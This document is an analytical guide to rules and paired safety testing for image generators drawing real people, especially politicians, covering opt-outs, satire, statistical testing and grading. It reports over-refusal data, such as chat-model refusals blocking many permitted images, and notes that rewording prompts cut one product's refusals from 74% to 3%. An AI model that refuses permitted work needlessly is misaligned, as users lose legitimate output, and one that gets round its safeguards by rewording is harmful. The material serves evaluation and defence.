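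A company could make the questions about likeness more precise by basing them on surveys of viewers. It might count a picture as a likeness if at least one in ten regular news readers can name the person without help. By that standard, the emoji with Donald Trump's hair would probably be a likeness. It might treat a picture as passing for a record if more than one in twenty people, shown it without a caption, take it for a photograph or an eyewitness drawing. A company couldn't survey people about every request, but it could use such surveys to train and check its filters.

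### Which answers change the outcome

If nothing in this table calls for a refusal, the company makes the picture.

| Question | Answer that changes the outcome | Outcome | Where reasonable providers could differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a real person recognisable? | No | Rules on likeness do not apply, but general content rules do | How many viewers must recognise the person |
| What does the picture show? | A sexual scene, a threat, a degrading ethnic or religious stereotype, or false voting instructions | Refuse in every style | Violent metaphors; nudity that is not sexual |
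| Is the person a minor? | Yes | Refuse photorealistic pictures and all mockery; allow friendly or neutral drawings | Whether to allow any picture of a real minor |
| Could it pass as a record? | Yes, and the scene would damage the person or mislead voters | Refuse, or offer an obvious cartoon | Whether a visible label is enough |
| Has the person opted out? | Yes | Refuse, unless the exception for criticism applies | Whether opt-outs should cover cartoons |
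| Does it visibly criticise public conduct? | Yes, the person is a serving politician, and nobody would take the picture for a record | Allow despite an opt-out | Whether to make this exception |

Purpose matters only when a serving politician has opted out. Otherwise, users don't need a critical purpose for ordinary ridicule, such as a drawing that exaggerates a minister's ears. When OpenAI introduced its opt-out in March 2025, it did not mention an exception for satire. Without one, a president who opts out can stop the generator from drawing any cartoon of the president, including one about a failed policy.

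The exception prevents this, but the company has to decide what counts as criticism. Joanne Jang argued that AI lab employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*. A company that shares this concern could limit serving politicians' opt-outs to photorealistic pictures, which would protect satire without anyone having to judge its purpose. An actor's opt-out could still cover cartoons, because actors do not hold public power that people need to be free to criticise.

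### Eight cases

The last column gives the outcome if a user asked for the same scene as a photograph.

| Case | Deciding answer | Outcome | Photographic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy figure of a president at a desk | Harmless scene, no opt-out | Allow | Allow |
| Toy-brick arrest of a head of government | Could not pass as a record | Allow | Refuse |
| Court artist's sketch of a senator at an invented trial | Could pass as a record | Refuse, or offer an obvious cartoon | Refuse |
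| Sexualised cartoon of an actor | Sexual scene | Refuse | Refuse |
| Caricature of a minister that uses an ethnic stereotype | Degrading stereotype | Refuse | Refuse |
| Cartoon of a mayor announcing a false voting date | False voting instructions | Refuse, or leave out the date | Refuse |
| Cartoon of a fifteen-year-old tennis champion with a trophy | Minor in a friendly drawing | Allow | Refuse |
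| Cartoon of a president who has opted out, asleep while the capital floods | Criticism of a serving politician | Allow | Refuse |

The toy-brick arrest is the most debatable of these cases. It suggests that the politician committed a crime, even to viewers who know the scene is invented. But a newspaper cartoonist can make the same suggestion, and a filter cannot determine whether it is fair. A cautious provider could allow the depiction of the arrest but refuse a caption that accuses the politician of a specific crime.

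Ethnic stereotypes are a difficult case because caricature exaggerates differences from an average face, so the result depends on whose faces are averaged. If a minister belongs to an ethnic minority and the average comes mostly from the majority, the drawing will exaggerate features that many members of the minority share. Using an average of faces from the minister's own group would bring out the minister's individual features instead. A reviewer can apply the same idea without calculation by asking whether the drawing would work equally well as an insult to other members of the group.

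A filter can catch the false voting date only if it has the correct one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) describes a generator released in February 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of January 2025. Such a model might have no information about an election called after that cutoff unless it searched the web. A company could check dates against an official source, or have the generator draw the mayor without a date.

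If the president has opted out, the exception for criticism lets a user get the cartoon about the flood but not the harmless toy at the desk. Users could also add a token criticism to get a picture that the company would otherwise refuse. Limiting politicians' opt-outs to photorealistic pictures would solve both problems, which is a good reason to prefer that rule.

### Pairing photographs with stylised versions

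Once a company has a rule, it can test whether its safeguards apply the rule equally well in every style. Testers write each request once for a photograph and once for each other style, such as toy bricks, a newspaper cartoon or an oil painting. They keep the person, scene and language the same and change only the words that specify the style.

What counts as a failure depends on the rule. If the rule forbids both versions, as it does for the sexualised actor, a failure is a forbidden picture that reaches the user. If the rule allows both, as it does for the president at a desk, a failure is a refusal or a picture that doesn't show what the user requested.

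The toy-brick arrest belongs in neither group, because the rule allows it in toy bricks and forbids it as a photograph. A generator that draws the first and refuses the second has followed the rule, so counting that pair would wrongly suggest a weakness. Testers should instead report how often the system handles both versions of such pairs correctly.

Testers can publish the categories of forbidden requests, such as threats or false voting instructions, and keep the requests themselves private. OpenAI bans unsolicited safety testing, so outsiders would need its permission. Testing protections against sexual content involving minors needs separate arrangements. OpenAI says its own testing in this area follows recommendations from Thorn, a child-safety organisation.

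The test also needs permitted requests that a cautious filter might wrongly refuse. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,600 harmless requests that sound harmful and 1,785 that are harmful. To find harmless requests near the boundary, they kept the ones that the AI model Chameleon often refused. This is efficient, but it favours requests like those that one model wrongly refuses. A test of political cartoons could add scenes from published newspaper cartoons, which professional editors have judged acceptable.

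Cheng and colleagues also showed that such a test can follow a particular company's rules. Their original instructions treated educational uses of copyrighted works as acceptable. When they changed the instructions to cover only authors who had died, the requests switched from subjects such as proprietary software to *Hamlet* and Van Gogh. Testers could likewise produce separate sets of requests for companies whose opt-outs cover cartoons and those whose opt-outs do not.

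One of their results shows why the two versions should differ only in style. In the category of illegal activities, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless requests but only 67% of the harmful ones. In one pair, it refused a harmless request for a video game scene but allowed the harmful counterpart, which was set in the real world. The language model that wrote the harmful versions also changed the wording and details of the scenes, so this result may not mean that filters are stricter about fiction.

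Testers also have to use the same product for both versions. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, DALL·E 3 refused 18.5% of the harmless requests through OpenAI's developer interface and 51.7% through ChatGPT. Each request should start a new conversation, because a chatbot may respond differently after a refusal. Sending the versions in random order on the same day reduces the risk that a filter update affects one style more than the other.

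The people in the requests should vary in fame. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, by researchers at Sony AI and Sony Group, tested fourteen generators on celebrities, fictional characters and logos. The generators refused requests for more popular subjects only 1.2 times as often as requests for less popular ones, but produced recognisable pictures of them 1.7 times as often. Testers who use only world leaders could overestimate how often a generator produces a recognisable cartoon of a less famous politician.

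### Grading the pictures

Each picture needs two grades, one for whether viewers can recognise the person and one for whether the picture breaks the rule. A sexual cartoon meant to depict an actor may look like nobody in particular. It then does not violate the actor's likeness but may still break a general rule on sexual content, and a single grade of "unsafe" would hide that difference.

The Sony researchers recorded refusals and recognisable pictures separately. The generators refused 7 of 56 requests for the actor Daniel Craig and accepted the other 49, but an automatic grader recognised a protected subject in only 19 of the pictures. Counting refusals alone could therefore overstate how often the generators depicted him. Half of the requests described Craig without naming him, which probably explains many of the poor likenesses.

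The automatic grader was unreliable. The researchers had chosen the best of 14 AI models after comparing them on 14,809 pictures, and it correctly decided whether a picture contained a recognisable subject 67.7% of the time. Always answering "no" would have been right 53.5% of the time. These errors would matter less in a paired test if they affected every style equally, but software recognises photographs of people more reliably than drawings. A grader that misses many stylised likenesses will make the safeguards look better on cartoons than they are.

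People who follow the news in the politician's country should therefore check a random sample of the automatic grades in each style, including pictures that the grader passed. Testers should ask them who is in the picture before mentioning any name, because a name can make a weak likeness convincing. For the same reason, the Sony researchers did not tell their grader whom the request had named.

Whoever judges whether a picture breaks the rule needs to see the request. Cheng and colleagues showed their graders both the request and the picture, because harms such as discrimination can be invisible in the picture alone. They used three AI models as graders and took the majority's answer. Zhang and colleagues went further and told their grader which details made each picture risky. With that help, a fairly small model classified 91.8% of risky pictures correctly. A grader told what to look for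 may also report it in pictures that don't contain it, so people should check these grades too.

Testers should also judge permitted requests by the finished picture. Cheng and colleagues rewrote harmless requests about illegal activities to avoid refusals. ChatGPT's refusal rate fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten requests kept their original meaning.

### A worked example with 300 pairs

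Suppose a company tests 300 requests that its rule forbids in any style, each written twice, once asking for a photograph and once for a cartoon. The numbers are invented. A failure is a forbidden picture that reaches the user.

| | Photographic version failed | Photographic version did not fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stylised version failed | 15 | 24 |
| Stylised version did not fail | 6 | 255 |

The safeguards failed on 39 of the 300 stylised requests (13%) and 21 of the 300 photographic ones (7%), a difference of 6 percentage points. They failed on only the stylised version in 24 pairs, only the photographic version in 6, and both versions in 15. The 15 shared failures cancel out, so the difference can also be calculated as (24 − 6) / 300.

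To find out whether chance could explain the difference, the company can use the exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired results with two possible outcomes. The test ignores the 270 pairs in which both versions had the same result, because they do not favour either style. In the other 30 pairs, exactly one version failed. If style made no difference, the failure in each of these pairs would be as likely to be the photograph as the cartoon, like the two sides of a coin. The test calculates how often 30 coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6, in either direction:

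p = 2 × [C(30,0) + C(30,1) + … + C(30,6)] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.0014

C(30,6) is the number of ways to choose which 6 of the 30 tosses come up heads, and 2³⁰ is the number of possible sequences of tosses. A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 700 tests, so the company has strong evidence that its safeguards are weaker on cartoons. The size of the weakness is less certain, with an approximate 95% confidence interval for the style difference of 2.5 to 9.5 percentage points.

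Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If the company treated the same results as two unrelated groups of 300 requests, a standard test would give a p-value of about 0.014, ten times the paired value. The number of pairs matters even more. With 50 pairs and the same failure rates, only the cartoon would fail in 4 pairs and only the photograph in 1. The style difference would still be 6 points, but p would be 0.375, so the company could easily dismiss a real weakness as chance.

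In September 2026, OpenAI used the exact McNemar test to compare its new image models with the previous one on the same requests. It made 60 comparisons and did not adjust for their number. At a significance threshold of 0.05, up to about three of the 60 would be expected to show a difference by chance alone. A company that tests many styles and kinds of content faces the same problem, so it should choose its main comparison in advance or use a stricter threshold.

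In the invented example, grading errors could hide much of the difference between cartoons and photographs. If the automatic grader detected 27 of the 39 failures on cartoons and 20 of the 21 on photographs, the measured difference would be only 2.3 points.

Generators can also respond differently to the same request, so testers may want several pictures of each version. They must then make the same number for both. If each picture has a 5% chance of breaking the rule, the chance of at least one violation is 5% for one picture but about 40% for ten. OpenAI ran its April 2026 requests again in thinking mode because the first run had produced too few forbidden pictures to measure how well the filters worked. Repeating requests gives a better estimate for those requests but adds little information about untested ones.

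The whole test also needs repeating over time, since Stability AI's blocking rate rose sharply two weeks before the 2024 election. Greene and colleagues suggest replacing old headlines with new ones on the same topics, so that the requests reflect current politics. A company could also rerun a fixed set of requests to see whether the filters had changed. Another company's results may not apply to its own product, since Greene and colleagues found that when OpenAI blocked a request, Stability AI blocked the same one only about 10% of the time.

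### The cost of stricter safeguards

A company could bring its style difference to zero by refusing every request, so it also needs to measure over-refusal. OpenAI's scores from March 2025 show the trade-off. A score of 1 would mean no forbidden pictures on the safety measure and no wrongful refusals on the over-refusal measure.

| Test requests | Safety: filters alone | Safety: with chat refusals | Avoiding over-refusal: filters alone | Avoiding over-refusal: with chat refusals |
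|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by outside testers, all categories | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Erotic content | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.912 | 0.884 |
| Violent, abusive or hateful imagery | 0.914 | 0.952 | 0.917 | 0.795 |
| Modelled on real use | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

Across all categories, the chat model's refusals improved safety by 1.6 percentage points but increased over-refusal by 8.5. Over-refusal rose most, by 12.2 points, for violent, abusive or hateful imagery. That category probably includes much of the content satirists use, but it has no separate score for cartoons.

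On requests modelled on real use, the chat model's refusals improved the safety score by 0.3 points and worsened the over-refusal score by the same amount. Most people who use an image generator, however, ask for permitted pictures. Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 requests are forbidden, and that the safety score applies to those and the over-refusal score to the rest. The refusals would then stop 3 more forbidden pictures and block 297 more permitted ones. That is worthwhile only if a forbidden picture does at least about a hundred times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. A sexual deepfake plausibly does, but a mildly insulting toy figure does not, so a company has good reason to be stricter about some kinds of content than others.

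Other generators show a similar pattern. Cheng and colleagues tested five systems and found a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety and over-refusal, where 1 means the two always rise together. But through the developer interface, DALL·E 3 did better than Google's Imagen 3 on both measures, refusing fewer harmless requests (18.5% against 29.1%) and responding safely to more harmful ones (67.4% against 57.5%). Better filters can therefore reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

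A clearer rule may help too. In its September 2025 tests of Sora 2, OpenAI generated videos with a version of the model that did not refuse requests, then measured how well its filters sorted them. The filters scored 98.4% for safety and 97.6% for avoiding over-refusal on sexual content that used a person's likeness, compared with 96.0% and 96.2% on sexual content that did not. This may be because a ban on sexualising real people leaves less room for judgement than a general rule about nudity. However, the two sets contained different videos, so one may have been easier to sort.

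More recent reports give less information. OpenAI's two system cards from 2026 give no over-refusal rates. Google DeepMind lists harassment and sexually explicit content among the things its February 2026 generator should not produce, and says specialists looked for weaknesses, but it publishes no rates for either kind of error.

The company in the invented example would need both measures to decide what to do about its 6-point style difference. It could probably remove the difference by refusing more cartoons of real people, but wrongful refusals of cartoons, measured on its permitted requests, might then rise from 5% to 15%. If most of the 24 cartoon-only failures were sexual, the company could tighten only its check for sexual content, with little effect on political cartoonists. If most were threats, a stricter check for threats would also block more legitimate satire, because cartoonists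 often use violent metaphors, such as a prime minister falling on a sword.
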